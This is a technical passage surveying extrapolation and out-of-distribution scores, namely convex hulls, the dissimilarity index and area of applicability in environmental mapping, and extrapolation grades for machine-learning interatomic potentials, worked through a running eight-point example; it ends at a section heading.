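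King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the tests were responding correctly to sparse data. If we divide each of ten variables into ten intervals, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and 1,000 observations can occupy at most one in ten million of them. King and Zeng repeated the simulation and measured the average distance from a case in one group to the nearest case in the other. This distance grew with fewer observations and more variables, as did the share of flagged inputs.

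They also objected to defining extrapolation by the distribution instead of the sample. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, however extreme, so under that definition no input could be outside normally distributed data. They conceded that their tests could be too conservative for a researcher who knew the distribution and the correct form of the model, but considered this rare.

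Sambanis and Michaelides asked whether an input comes from the training distribution, while King and Zeng asked whether the sample contains enough similar cases to support a prediction. Sambanis and Michaelides's objection is serious for anyone using the hull to detect OOD inputs, because the rate of false alarms depends on the sample size and the number of variables.

With one variable and 100 training points, a new input from the same continuous distribution falls outside the range of the data with probability 2/101, or about 2%. The rate can be far higher with only a few points in two dimensions. In the running example, six of the eight training points are corners of the hull, and each of the six lies outside the hull of the other seven points.

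### Images and other data with many dimensions

With enough variables, almost every new input is outside the hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to zero unless N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, this is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

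Balestriero and colleagues state that the probability tends to one above this number, but the condition is best read as a minimum, because 10¹³ points would not be nearly enough in 100 dimensions. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface. Suppose a flat plane cuts the ball through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre. If no training point lies beyond the plane, the new point is outside the hull. The slice beyond the plane holds about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶ of the ball's volume, so 10¹³ training points would almost certainly leave it empty.

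Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new input falling inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the data. Real images are not spread evenly through a ball and may occupy a simpler region, but this does not make new images more likely to fall inside the hull if the region is curved. For example, each point on a circle can be described by one number, its angle, yet any new point on the circle is outside the hull of all the others.

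They then tested images from ImageNet, with about a million training images and 100,000 test images. They computed features with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that describes each image with 512 numbers, and kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers. For comparison, they used an untrained copy of the network and a random linear combination of the pixels. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

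| Source of the features | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random combination of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Training the network did not move the test images into the convex hull. Using all 512 features could not increase the share inside the hull, because adding variables never moves an input into it.

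These test images come from the same collection as the training images, and networks classify many such images correctly. So in spaces like these, being outside the hull doesn't indicate that an image is unfamiliar or that a prediction is wrong. If all familiar and unfamiliar images are outside, they get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of extrapolation is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform. But with almost no images inside the hull to compare with those outside, the result doesn't show that the hull is uninformative where there are images in both groups. It also doesn't show whether the distance to the hull is useful.

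*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* compared classifier performance inside and outside the hull on 109 data sets, with between 2 and 3,758 variables. It used F1, a score that combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. All three classifiers did modestly better on test points inside the hull. The average F1 was 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for a support vector machine, and 0.88 and 0.82 for a random forest. Part of the difference may come from the data sets themselves, since a data set whose test points are all outside the hull can contribute only to the outside average.

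### How far outside the hull images lie

Measuring an image's distance from the hull gives a less extreme result than checking whether the image is inside it. In the circle example, if 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, every new point on the circle is outside their hull, but by less than 0.000005.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the convex hull of the training images. The distance to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averages 10%. Random points would be much farther away. *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) explains that each test image has a few similar training images, which are much closer to it than a random point would be.

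Whether 10% of the diameter is a small distance depends on the comparison. The diameter is the distance between the two most different training images, 13,621 in units of pixel brightness, but two training images chosen at random are only 4,838 apart on average. The average test image's distance from the hull is about 28% of that average, and the farthest test image's is about 72%.

The difference between a test image and the nearest point of the hull also contains information that the classifier needs. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test image with that nearest point, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements were often so vague that a person would struggle to classify them, partly because the hull consists of blends of training images, and most blends do not look like photographs. For example, the average of all 50,000 training images is well inside the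 hull, but it does not resemble the images the network learned from.

Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how unlike the training data an image is. The CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull are mostly those with large areas of black or white, which are the extreme values a pixel can take. Yousefzadeh and Mollick repeated the measurement with 64 features from the last hidden layer of a trained network. All the test images were still outside the hull, but the farthest ones now seemed to resemble few training images.

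Some evidence suggests that the distance is useful. Yousefzadeh reports that he and Huang used 100 features to measure how far each test image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was from the hull of each digit's training images. These distances were enough to predict the correct digit for more than 98.5% of the test images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also cite experiments by Webb and colleagues in which neural networks tended to do worse on simple visual analogies as the distance to the hull grew. Yousefzadeh thought that the geometry of the data might help to detect OOD images, but he did not test the distance for this purpose, and he warned that it would be hard to say where outside the hull such images begin.

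### The enlarged hull and mixtures of examples

If nearly all familiar inputs lie slightly outside the hull, one remedy is to enlarge it. Maragno and colleagues did this for problems in which a computer searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the cheapest basket of food aid that people will find palatable. Such a search can choose an input far from the data, where the prediction looks good only because it is wrong. Restricting the search to the original hull prevents this, but it may also rule out good solutions just outside.

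Zhu and Burer's enlarged hull contains every point within a chosen radius of the ordinary hull. Testing whether an input falls inside it is the same as using the distance to the ordinary hull as the score and the radius as the threshold. The user has to supply the radius. A natural choice is the distance that covers 95% of familiar inputs kept out of training, which would limit the false alarms that Sambanis and Michaelides complained about to about 5% of familiar inputs. In the eight-point example, any radius above 0.71 admits the edge point, and every radius admits the gap point.

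Zhu and Burer instead account for the model's output by adding the measured response to each training point as an extra coordinate and building the hull in this larger space. A new input is acceptable only if some weighted average of the training points reproduces both the input and the model's prediction for it. In tests on problems with known answers, this usually gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen solution than earlier methods.

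This version can reject predictions at the gap point, but it may reject a correct prediction and accept a wrong one. Suppose again that the true response is (x₁ − 5)², which is 16 or 25 at every training point and 0 at the gap point. Weighted averages of the training points that reproduce the gap point have responses between 16 and 25, so the extended hull would accept the linear model's prediction of 20.5, which is badly wrong, and reject the correct prediction of 0.

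Jonathan Crabbé and colleagues used mixtures of examples to explain a network's predictions in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021). Their method, SimplEx, computes the network's features for each example in a corpus that the user chooses. For a new input, it finds the weighted average of the corpus features closest to the input's features, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The weights show which examples are similar to the input in the network's features. The remaining difference, called the residual, shows how much of the input the corpus cannot account for.

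The residual is the distance to the hull of the corpus in feature space, so it can serve as an extrapolation score. It also depends on the choice of corpus, so a small corpus may leave a large residual for an input that closely resembles training examples left out of the corpus. With the eight training points as the corpus and their coordinates as the features, the edge point would have a residual of 0.71, with almost all the weight on its neighbour (0,1). The gap point would have a residual of zero, and SimplEx could explain it equally well as half (0,0) and half (10,10) or as half (1,1) and half (9,9).

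## Distance to the nearest training example in environmental mapping

The gap point passes the hull test because a mixture of distant training points reproduces it. The distance to the nearest training point doesn't have this weakness. One well-developed score based on this distance comes from environmental mapping, where a model trained at a few hundred field sites often has to predict for a whole continent. For example, *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) uses 703 vegetation plots to map the number of plant species across South America, an area of 226,962 pixels.

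An environmental mapping model predicts from variables known for every pixel, such as temperature, rainfall and elevation. A distant valley may have nearly the same climate as a training site, while a mountain top a few kilometres away may be unlike anything in the training data. The relevant distance is therefore the difference between a pixel's predictor values and those of a training site.

### Why a random forest's spread stays constant outside the data

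Many of these maps come from random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the field sites. A tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean temperature is above 24°C. Researchers often use the spread of the trees' predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

This spread in the trees' predictions cannot grow as an input moves further outside the range of the training data. Every split in a tree divides the training sites into two groups, so if the hottest site is at 30°C, no tree splits at a higher temperature. Two inputs that differ only in temperature, one at 31°C and the other at 50°C, therefore follow the same path through each tree and get the same prediction from it. The spread is the same for both inputs.

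Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, give an example with a single predictor. They fitted a linear regression to one set of points and a random forest to another that followed a more complex curve. The regression's prediction interval widened with distance from the centre of the data. The forest's interval, which they computed from the predictions of individual trees, stayed the same width outside the data, even though predictions there were highly unreliable. They add that such intervals don't reflect how hard it is to predict in large gaps between training points.

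### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma proposed the dissimilarity index, a score that uses the model only to determine how much each predictor matters. It takes four steps to compute.

The first step is to standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean over the training sites and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts predictors measured in degrees and millimetres on a common scale. The second step is to multiply each standardised predictor by its importance in the model. For a random forest, importance can be the increase in mean squared error after randomly shuffling that predictor's values.

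The third step is to measure the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the new input to every training point and keep the smallest. The fourth is to divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points. For an input x and training points t₁, …, tₙ, the index is

D(x) = (smallest d(x, tᵢ)) / (average d between training points)

where d(a, b) = √( sum over the predictors j of (wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)/sⱼ)² )

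Here wⱼ is the importance of predictor j and sⱼ is the predictor's standard deviation. An index of 0 means the input matches some training point on every predictor with a non-zero weight. An index above 1 means the input is farther from its nearest training point than two training points typically are from each other. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the index, because the division in the last step cancels the factor of two.

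In one simulated map of Europe, based on 50 random sites, the predictors' importances ranged from 1.5 to 12. A difference of one standard deviation in the most important predictor therefore counted eight times as much as the same difference in the least important. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the true error across the map. This fell to 0.62 when all the predictors were weighted equally. The spread of predictions among the random forest's trees had a very different geographical pattern from the errors.

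### How cross-validation sets the threshold

Meyer and Pebesma turn the index into a yes-or-no decision with a threshold taken from cross-validation, the usual way of estimating a model's error. Cross-validation splits the training data into groups called folds, then leaves out each fold in turn, trains a model on the rest and measures its error on the fold left out. The resulting estimate is based on errors at the distances between the left-out points and the data used for training, so there is little reason to expect it to hold at much greater distances.

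They therefore also compute the index for every training point, using its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold, and derive the threshold from these values. Pixels whose index doesn't exceed the threshold make up the area of applicability, where the model's average error should be about the same as its cross-validation error.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the threshold in their 2020 preprint using artificial maps whose true values were known everywhere. They combined six climate variables for Europe into 81 response variables. For each response variable, they drew three random samples of each size (25, 50, 75 and 100 sites), giving 972 mapping tasks. They trained a random forest for each task on 19 climate variables, including the original six, and estimated its error by random ten-fold cross-validation.

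Meyer and Pebesma then tried six thresholds, from the 0.25 quantile of the training points' index values up to the maximum. They measured error as the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. At the 0.95 quantile, the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area differed by only 0.002 on average, while the errors outside were much larger. They recommended this threshold but had reservations because all 972 tasks had a similar design.

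The published version, Meyer and Pebesma (2021), *Predicting into unknown space?*, replaced the quantile with the largest index among the training points after removing outliers. An outlier is any value above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles. This is still the default rule in their R package, CAST, according to its manual, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2026), *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*.

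For the map based on 50 sites, the new rule raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.64. The simulated response ranged from 0 to 1. The cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it.

The index is less informative about differences in error within the area. Meyer and Pebesma used cross-validation to convert each index value into an expected error, then compared the expected and true errors inside the area. Across the 972 tasks, the average R², the share of variation in the true error that the expected error accounts for, was only 0.21.

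### The choice of folds

The size of the area depends on how the researcher forms the folds. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every point had a close neighbour from its own cluster in another fold, so the threshold was low and the area small. The cross-validation error was 0.019 and the true error inside the area was 0.022. Leaving out whole clusters gave a much larger area, with a cross-validation error of 0.036 and a true error inside it of 0.046.

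Both areas are correct in that each roughly matches its own error estimate. A map is misleading if it combines the low error of the first with the large area of the second.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) recommend folds that resemble the task the model will face. Nearest neighbour distance matching, for example, chooses folds so that held-out sites are about as far from the remaining sites as the map's pixels are from the field sites. These distances are usually geographical. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat a wide gap between clusters of sites much like a new region, even when the gap is inside the convex hull.

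They tested the approach on simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. It gave reliable error estimates when the training sites were placed randomly, unevenly or in clusters. It underestimated the error when all the sites were in one region and the map covered another, because no choice of folds could reproduce conditions absent from the training data. Restricting the comparison to the area of applicability brought the estimated and true errors closer together.

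### The index in the eight-point example

In the eight-point example, both coordinates have the same standard deviation, so with equal weights the index is the distance to the nearest training point divided by 7.77, the average distance between pairs of training points. The gap point is 5.66 from its nearest neighbours, (1,1) and (9,9), so its index is 0.73. The edge point is 1 from (0,1), so its index is 0.13.

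Leave-one-out validation, in which each point is its own fold, is a natural choice with only eight points. Every training point's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so all eight have an index of 0.13, which is therefore the threshold under both the old and the new rule. The gap point is outside the area and the edge point is inside, the opposite of the results from leverage and the convex hull. The edge point is exactly at the threshold, so moving it any farther from the square would put it outside.

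If each square is its own fold instead, every point is at least 11.3 from the nearest point in the other fold. This raises the threshold to about 1.64, which is high enough to include the gap point and even (17,17).

| Input | Dissimilarity index | Inside the area, leaving out one point at a time? | Inside the area, leaving out one square at a time? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Gap point (5,5) | 0.73 | No | Yes |
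| Edge point (0,2) | 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| (17,17) | 1.27 | No | Yes |

The larger area comes with a much larger error estimate. Suppose again that the true response is (x₁ − 5)² and the model is a straight-line fit. The cross-validation RMSE is 7.6 when leaving out one point at a time and 81.5 when leaving out one square, because a line fitted to one square has large errors in the other. The model's actual error at the gap point, which only the larger area includes, is 20.5, well above the first estimate and well below the second.

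### Counting similar training points

An input close to a single isolated training point gets the same index as an input equally close to dozens of training points, although the second prediction has much more evidence behind it. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training points within the area's threshold distance of the input, and call this count the local point density. It is zero outside the area and at least one inside. A high count means that the data support the input well, so the count needs a minus sign to serve as an extrapolation score.

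The count is 0 for the gap point and 1 for the edge point, whose only similar training point is (0,1).

Schumacher and colleagues tested the count on a simulated response for Europe, again with known true values, using 19 climate variables and a random forest. They placed 100 training sites either at random or in ten clusters of ten, each cluster within a radius of 100 km. They chose the folds by nearest neighbour distance matching, which for the random sites amounted to ordinary random folds.

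| Training sites | Cross-validation RMSE | True RMSE, whole map | True RMSE inside the area | Share of map inside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 90.1% |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 96.1% |

With random sites, leaving out a tenth of the map more than halved the error. The RMSE outside the area works out to about 0.3 for the random sites and 0.4 for the clustered ones, because the squared errors inside and outside must average to the squared error for the whole map. The cross-validation error was close to the true error inside the area for random sites but clearly too high for clustered ones.

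These errors test the area of applicability, whose boundary depends only on the nearest training point. To compare density with distance inside the area, Schumacher and colleagues used the cross-validation results to fit one curve relating density to RMSE and another relating the dissimilarity index to RMSE, then checked both against the true errors. Density was the better predictor, with an R² of 0.74 compared with 0.57 for the index when sites were random, and 0.71 compared with 0.40 when they were clustered. In some places, however, density greatly overestimated the error.

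The R² values are for groups of pixels with similar scores, and errors at individual pixels vary more. The simulated response was also a clear function of the climate variables, so most of the error came from a lack of similar training sites. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relationship in real data, where missing predictors can matter more than missing sites.

On the map of South American plant species, the two measures differ most visibly in the western Amazon. Pixels there have a low dissimilarity index but few similar plots, which is a reason for caution that the index alone doesn't show. Parts of Patagonia and the Andes have no similar plots at all and are outside the area of applicability.

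### Assumptions and cost

The index assumes that a predictor's importance in the model reflects how much it matters for new inputs. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the weighting has no formal statistical justification. Importance is also estimated from the training data, so if all the training sites have similar soil, the model cannot learn what soil does, and soil gets little weight even at new locations where it is completely different. In the eight-point example, if the model gave the second coordinate no weight, the edge point and (0,200) would both have an index of 0.

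A second assumption is that Euclidean distance is meaningful for the chosen predictors. Taking the logarithm of rainfall hardly affects a random forest, because its trees depend on the order of the values, but it can change which site is nearest. A pixel with 400 mm of rain is closer to a site with 100 mm than to one with 1,000 mm. On a logarithmic scale, it is closer to the 1,000 mm site.

Correlated predictors cause a related problem, since including two nearly identical temperature variables counts the same difference twice. Mahalanobis distance corrects for such correlations, and CAST offers it as an option. According to the manual, this option takes considerably longer, and only the Euclidean version has been tested.

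The amount of computation depends on the number of training points, because the basic method compares each new input with all of them. With n training points and p predictors, this takes roughly np multiplications per input, whereas leverage takes about p² regardless of the size of the training set. The South American map required about 160 million distances, each across five predictors. The index also needs the average distance between training points, but only has to calculate it once.

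Schumacher and colleagues report very long computing times for large data sets and suggest using a random subset of the training points or limiting their number. To save time when mapping large areas, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) recommends computing the training points' own index values first and then processing the map in tiles on several processors.

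### Old-growth forests and satellite embeddings

Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, trained a model to find old-growth forest in the Făgăraș Mountains of Romania. Of the model's 134 predictors, 128 were an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each pixel from a year of satellite data. In the study region, 98.4% of the forest was below the threshold of 0.443 and therefore within the area of applicability.

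They then computed the index for the 9.90 million hectares of forest in the whole Carpathian range. About 65% of the forest was inside the area of applicability, but the share was only 18.3% below 400 metres and 32.0% above 2,000 metres. The forests outside the area are good places to collect more training data.

Ratsakatika and colleagues caution that being inside the area means having similar predictor values, and they did not test the model's accuracy elsewhere in the Carpathians. They scored the model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more old-growth forest with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and one with no skill would have scored 0.21. Their model scored 0.84 with ordinary spatial folds, but 0.73 when they also removed training data within 10 km of the fold being tested. They used folds without this buffer to set the threshold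 for being inside the area, so the lower score may be a better guide to the model's accuracy in other parts of the range.

An embedding's individual numbers often mix unrelated properties of the land, so two very different places can have embeddings that are close together. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tried to reduce this problem by converting each embedding into 1,024 numbers, of which only about 16 are non-zero for a typical pixel. They trained simple models to predict tree height and elevation, and ran 88 tests for each. The tests reused 16 sets of 1,000 pixels, which were separated from the training data by different amounts, either in kilometres or in climate. For each test pixel, they measured the average distance to its five nearest training pixels, weighting each number by its importance.

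For tree height, distances in the new code ranked the errors better than distances in the original embedding in 77 of the 88 tests with one embedding and 75 with another. For elevation, the new code brought no consistent improvement. An untrained random code helped as much as the learned one with tree height on the first embedding, but only about a third as much on the second. Benson and colleagues conclude that users should check the distance against actual errors for each new quantity they predict.

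Even with well-chosen predictors, distance from the training data cannot show whether the predictors relate differently to the quantity being mapped. If forests with the same embedding grow taller in a new region, their distance stays the same, and only measurements of trees in that region can show that the predicted heights are wrong.

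## Extrapolation grades in simulations of atoms

When a simulation of atoms produces an input unlike the model's training data, a program can calculate the correct answer during the simulation, but the calculation is slow. An extrapolation score can therefore determine when to run it.

A molecular dynamics simulation computes the force on every atom, advances the atoms' positions by a short time step, often one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Density functional theory, the usual way to approximate the forces from quantum mechanics, typically limits a simulation to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (one picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds). A machine-learning interatomic potential is a model trained to reproduce the results of these calculations much faster. Its input is a configuration, meaning the positions and elements of a group of atoms, and its output is their energy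 and the forces on them.

Errors can build up in a simulation of atoms because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced. In *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016) simulated lithium at its melting temperature with a potential trained on a fixed set of configurations. About every 15 picoseconds, the simulation collapsed into an unphysical state with some atoms less than one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres) apart. They estimate that a simulation with quantum forces would run for about 10¹⁰ seconds, or three centuries, before atoms came that close. To give warning before a collapse, they proposed the extrapolation grade, a score that is fast enough to compute at every step.

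### Combining training configurations to reproduce a new one

The grade was designed for potentials that are linear in their weights. Such a potential predicts the energy of a configuration x as

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₘbₘ(x)

Here b₁ to bₘ are fixed functions that describe the arrangement of the atoms, and θ₁ to θₘ are the weights. Each configuration therefore gives a row of m numbers, b(x), as each input does in linear regression.

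Determining m weights requires at least m training configurations. Suppose we choose exactly m, called the active set, and stack their rows in a square matrix A. If the energies contain independent noise of variance σ², the covariance matrix of the weights is σ²(A′A)⁻¹, by the same derivation as for leverage. Its determinant, σ²ᵐ/det(A)², measures the overall uncertainty in the weights. The best active set therefore maximises |det(A)|, a criterion statisticians call D-optimality. Since |det(A)| is the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the m rows, maximising it favours configurations that are extreme and unlike one another.

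To score a new configuration, write its row as a combination of the active rows a₁, …, aₘ:

b(x) = c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ, or c = b(x)A⁻¹

The extrapolation grade γ is the largest absolute value among the coefficients c₁, …, cₘ.

A grade above 1 means that swapping in the new configuration could increase |det(A)|. If b(x) replaces row k of A, the new determinant is a sum of m terms, one for each active row in the combination, because a determinant is linear in each row. All but one of these terms contain the same row twice and equal zero. The remaining term is cₖ times the old determinant. The swap therefore multiplies |det(A)| by |cₖ|, and the grade is the largest factor that any single swap can achieve.

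If the potential reproduces the energies E₁, …, Eₘ of the active set exactly, the coefficients also determine its prediction, E(x) = c₁E₁ + … + cₘEₘ. Podryabinkin and Shapeev say that the potential interpolates when every coefficient is between −1 and 1. This is looser than membership of the convex hull, which requires non-negative weights that sum to one. The grade is also closely related to leverage, because the sum of the squared coefficients is b(x)(A′A)⁻¹b(x)′, which would be the leverage of the new configuration if the active set were the whole training set.

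Trying every possible active set would take far too long, so the method uses an existing algorithm called MaxVol. It starts with any m rows that give a non-zero determinant and computes the coefficients of every training row. While the largest absolute coefficient is above a limit just over 1, it swaps the corresponding rows and updates the coefficients. When it stops, every training row has a grade of about 1 or less. No single swap would then increase the determinant much, but a different active set could still give a larger one.

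Training on extreme configurations can make a simulation more stable but increase the model's typical error. Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate this trade-off with a single variable x between −4 and 4. The true energy is x² + x³e^(−x²/2), and the model is θ₁x² + θ₂x³. A least-squares fit that gives more weight to common, low-energy values of x has a typical error of 0.25. But its predicted energy falls as x decreases below about −3, so a simulation could escape in that direction and never return. The two points with the largest determinant are −4 and 4. Fitting the model to these raises the typical error to 0.46 but keeps the predicted energy rising towards both ends.

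### The grade in the eight-point example

In the eight-point example, a linear model with an intercept gives each point (x, y) the row (1, x, y). The active set then has three points, and |det(A)| is twice the area of the triangle they form. One of the largest triangles has corners (1,0), (0,1) and (10,10), which give |det(A)| = 19.

The gap point has coefficients 5/19, 5/19 and 9/19, so its grade is 0.47. The edge point has coefficients −10/19, 28/19 and 1/19, so its grade is 1.47. Like leverage and the convex hull, MaxVol accepts the gap point and rejects the edge point.

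The triangle with corners (0,0), (10,9) and (9,10) has the same determinant. With this active set, the gap point's grade is still 0.47, but the edge point's grade falls to 1.05. The grade of (17,17) changes more, from 1.74 with the first triangle to 0.89 with the second, so the point is rejected only with the first. The starting rows can affect which of the two triangles MaxVol finds.

*Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the active set as representing the convex hull of the training data. But the region where the grade is at most 1 is larger than the hull. In the example, this region is a triangle with the three active points at the midpoints of its sides. Its area is 38, twice that of the hull, and it extends to (−9,−9) with the first active set and (19,19) with the second.

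### One threshold for learning and another for stopping

In practice, a grade slightly above 1 is rarely a reason to stop a simulation. Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested several thresholds on lithium at 300 K, running a quantum calculation and retraining the potential whenever the grade exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduced the number of quantum calculations from 3,712 to 873, with almost no change in the force errors. Raising it to 11 reduced the number to 397. The typical force error stayed about the same, but the largest rose from 0.13 to 0.31 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å).

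The grade also gave a rough estimate of the error. For 95% of the lithium configurations, the typical force error, in eV/Å, was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade. So a grade of 2 suggested an error between 0.08 and 0.44 eV/Å.

Later work uses two thresholds. *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (Gubaev, Podryabinkin and colleagues, 2018) used the lower one to select structures for training and the higher one to stop a calculation. Meng and colleagues report recommended values of 2.1 and 10. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Klimanova, Rybin and Shapeev, 2024) used the same values to find where molecules such as carbon monoxide settle on metal surfaces.

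With these values, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the simulation and save every configuration with a grade above 2.1.
2. Stop if the grade exceeds 10.
3. Use MaxVol to discard saved configurations that add little to the others.
4. Run quantum calculations on the rest, add them to the training set and retrain the potential.
5. Restart the simulation, and repeat until it finishes without a grade above 10.

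The thresholds come from experience. Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020) report in *The MLIP package* that values of about 1.1 to 5 for selecting and 3 to 20 for stopping had suited every system tried by then, but they advise researchers to run their own tests. They restart the simulation after retraining because changing the potential partway through would interfere with energy conservation.

Their simulation of aluminium at 900 K shows why test error alone is not enough to judge a potential. They started with ten training configurations and thresholds of 3 and 10. The first potential had a force error of 13.5% on separate test configurations, yet its simulation had to stop after a single step. After 58 rounds and 225 more configurations, the simulation completed all 10,000 steps, although the test error had fallen only to 12%.

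Simulations of lithium at its melting temperature failed every 15 picoseconds until the model learned from configurations with high extrapolation grades. With this learning, Podryabinkin and Shapeev ran the equivalent of half a microsecond without a failure, using about 50 additional quantum calculations. An older approach, which added a configuration every 100 steps regardless of its grade, needed 1,500 additional calculations and still failed after about 150 picoseconds. Podryabinkin and Shapeev note that adding configurations more often, as the original version of that approach did, would have made it more reliable but required more computation.

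It also matters whether the grade applies to a whole configuration or to each atom's surroundings. A failure usually begins with a few atoms, and summing over the whole configuration can hide them. From 24,000 lithium configurations, Podryabinkin and Shapeev selected about 100 in several ways and trained a potential on each selection. At 300 K, the potential lasted an average of 0.66 nanoseconds before failing when they selected by whole configuration, and 3.84 nanoseconds when they selected by each atom's surroundings. A potential trained on all 24,000 configurations lasted only 0.18 nanoseconds.

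### Cost and the assumption of linearity

Once the program has stored A⁻¹, grading a configuration takes about m² multiplications, the same number as computing leverage. The row b(x) requires no extra computation because the potential already computes it to predict the energy. Grading each of N atoms separately takes about Nm² multiplications. Swapping a row of A also takes about m² multiplications, because a standard formula updates the inverse without recomputing it from scratch.

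Selecting the active set can be more demanding. With 1,000 functions and a million atomic environments, the matrix of training rows has a billion entries. *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026) reports that one tool ran out of memory on a data set with 16 elements and more than 100,000 structures.

The derivation assumes that the energy is linear in the weights. For nonlinear potentials, Gubaev and colleagues replace each bⱼ(x) with the derivative of the predicted energy with respect to parameter j. This treats the potential as linear near its fitted parameters, which is reasonable only if those parameters are already close to their best values. It also gives A one row and one column per parameter, so a network with a million parameters would need a matrix with 10¹² entries.

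A simpler option is to ignore the non-linear part. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, compared grades calculated with and without it for copper, using a potential that was only mildly non-linear. Both versions placed almost the same structures above and below a grade of 1, and the simpler one took much less computation. Errors remained fairly small up to grades of about 10. They found no structures with a low grade and a large error, although some had a high grade and a small error. An ensemble, which measures disagreement among several trained models, performed about as well but took more computation.

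As with leverage, a low grade doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction if the true energy isn't linear in the same functions.

### The calibrated Mahalanobis grade

Some newer potentials cover much of the periodic table, and their training data contain many separate groups of atomic environments. In October 2026, Lysogorskiy and colleagues introduced the calibrated Mahalanobis (CALM) grade for GRACE, a family of such potentials. The grade scores each atom from the network's features for that atom and its neighbours.

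CALM first sorts the training atoms of each element into clusters in feature space, and computes the mean and covariance of each cluster. The number of clusters can differ between elements, and clusters with too few atoms for a reliable covariance merge with their neighbours. For a new atom, CALM finds the nearest cluster centre of the same element and computes the Mahalanobis distance M to it. The grade is

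γ = M/t, where t = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median is the median distance of the training atoms in the cluster. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median amount by which those distances differ from that value. For normally distributed values, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so t is then three standard deviations above the median. Using medians keeps a few extreme training atoms from raising the threshold too much. Across the GRACE models, between 2% and 5% of training atoms have a grade above 1, whereas with MaxVol all of them have grades of about 1 or below.

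If each square in the eight-point example is a cluster, its standard deviation is 0.5 in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre is 12.7 for the gap point and 3.2 for the edge point, which reverses the order that MaxVol gave. Every training point is 1.41 from its own centre, so t is 1.41. The gap point's grade is therefore 9.0 and the edge point's is 2.2, so both are outside.

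| Input | MaxVol, first active set | MaxVol, second active set | Distance to nearest cluster | CALM grade | MaxVol within each cluster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap point (5,5) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Edge point (0,2) | 1.47 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (17,17) | 1.74 | 0.89 | 21.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The last column shows that the reversal comes from the clusters, not the Mahalanobis distance. To compute this column, we subtract the cluster's centre from every point and choose a separate active set for each square. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also used several active sets for varied data.

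### Why the choice of features matters

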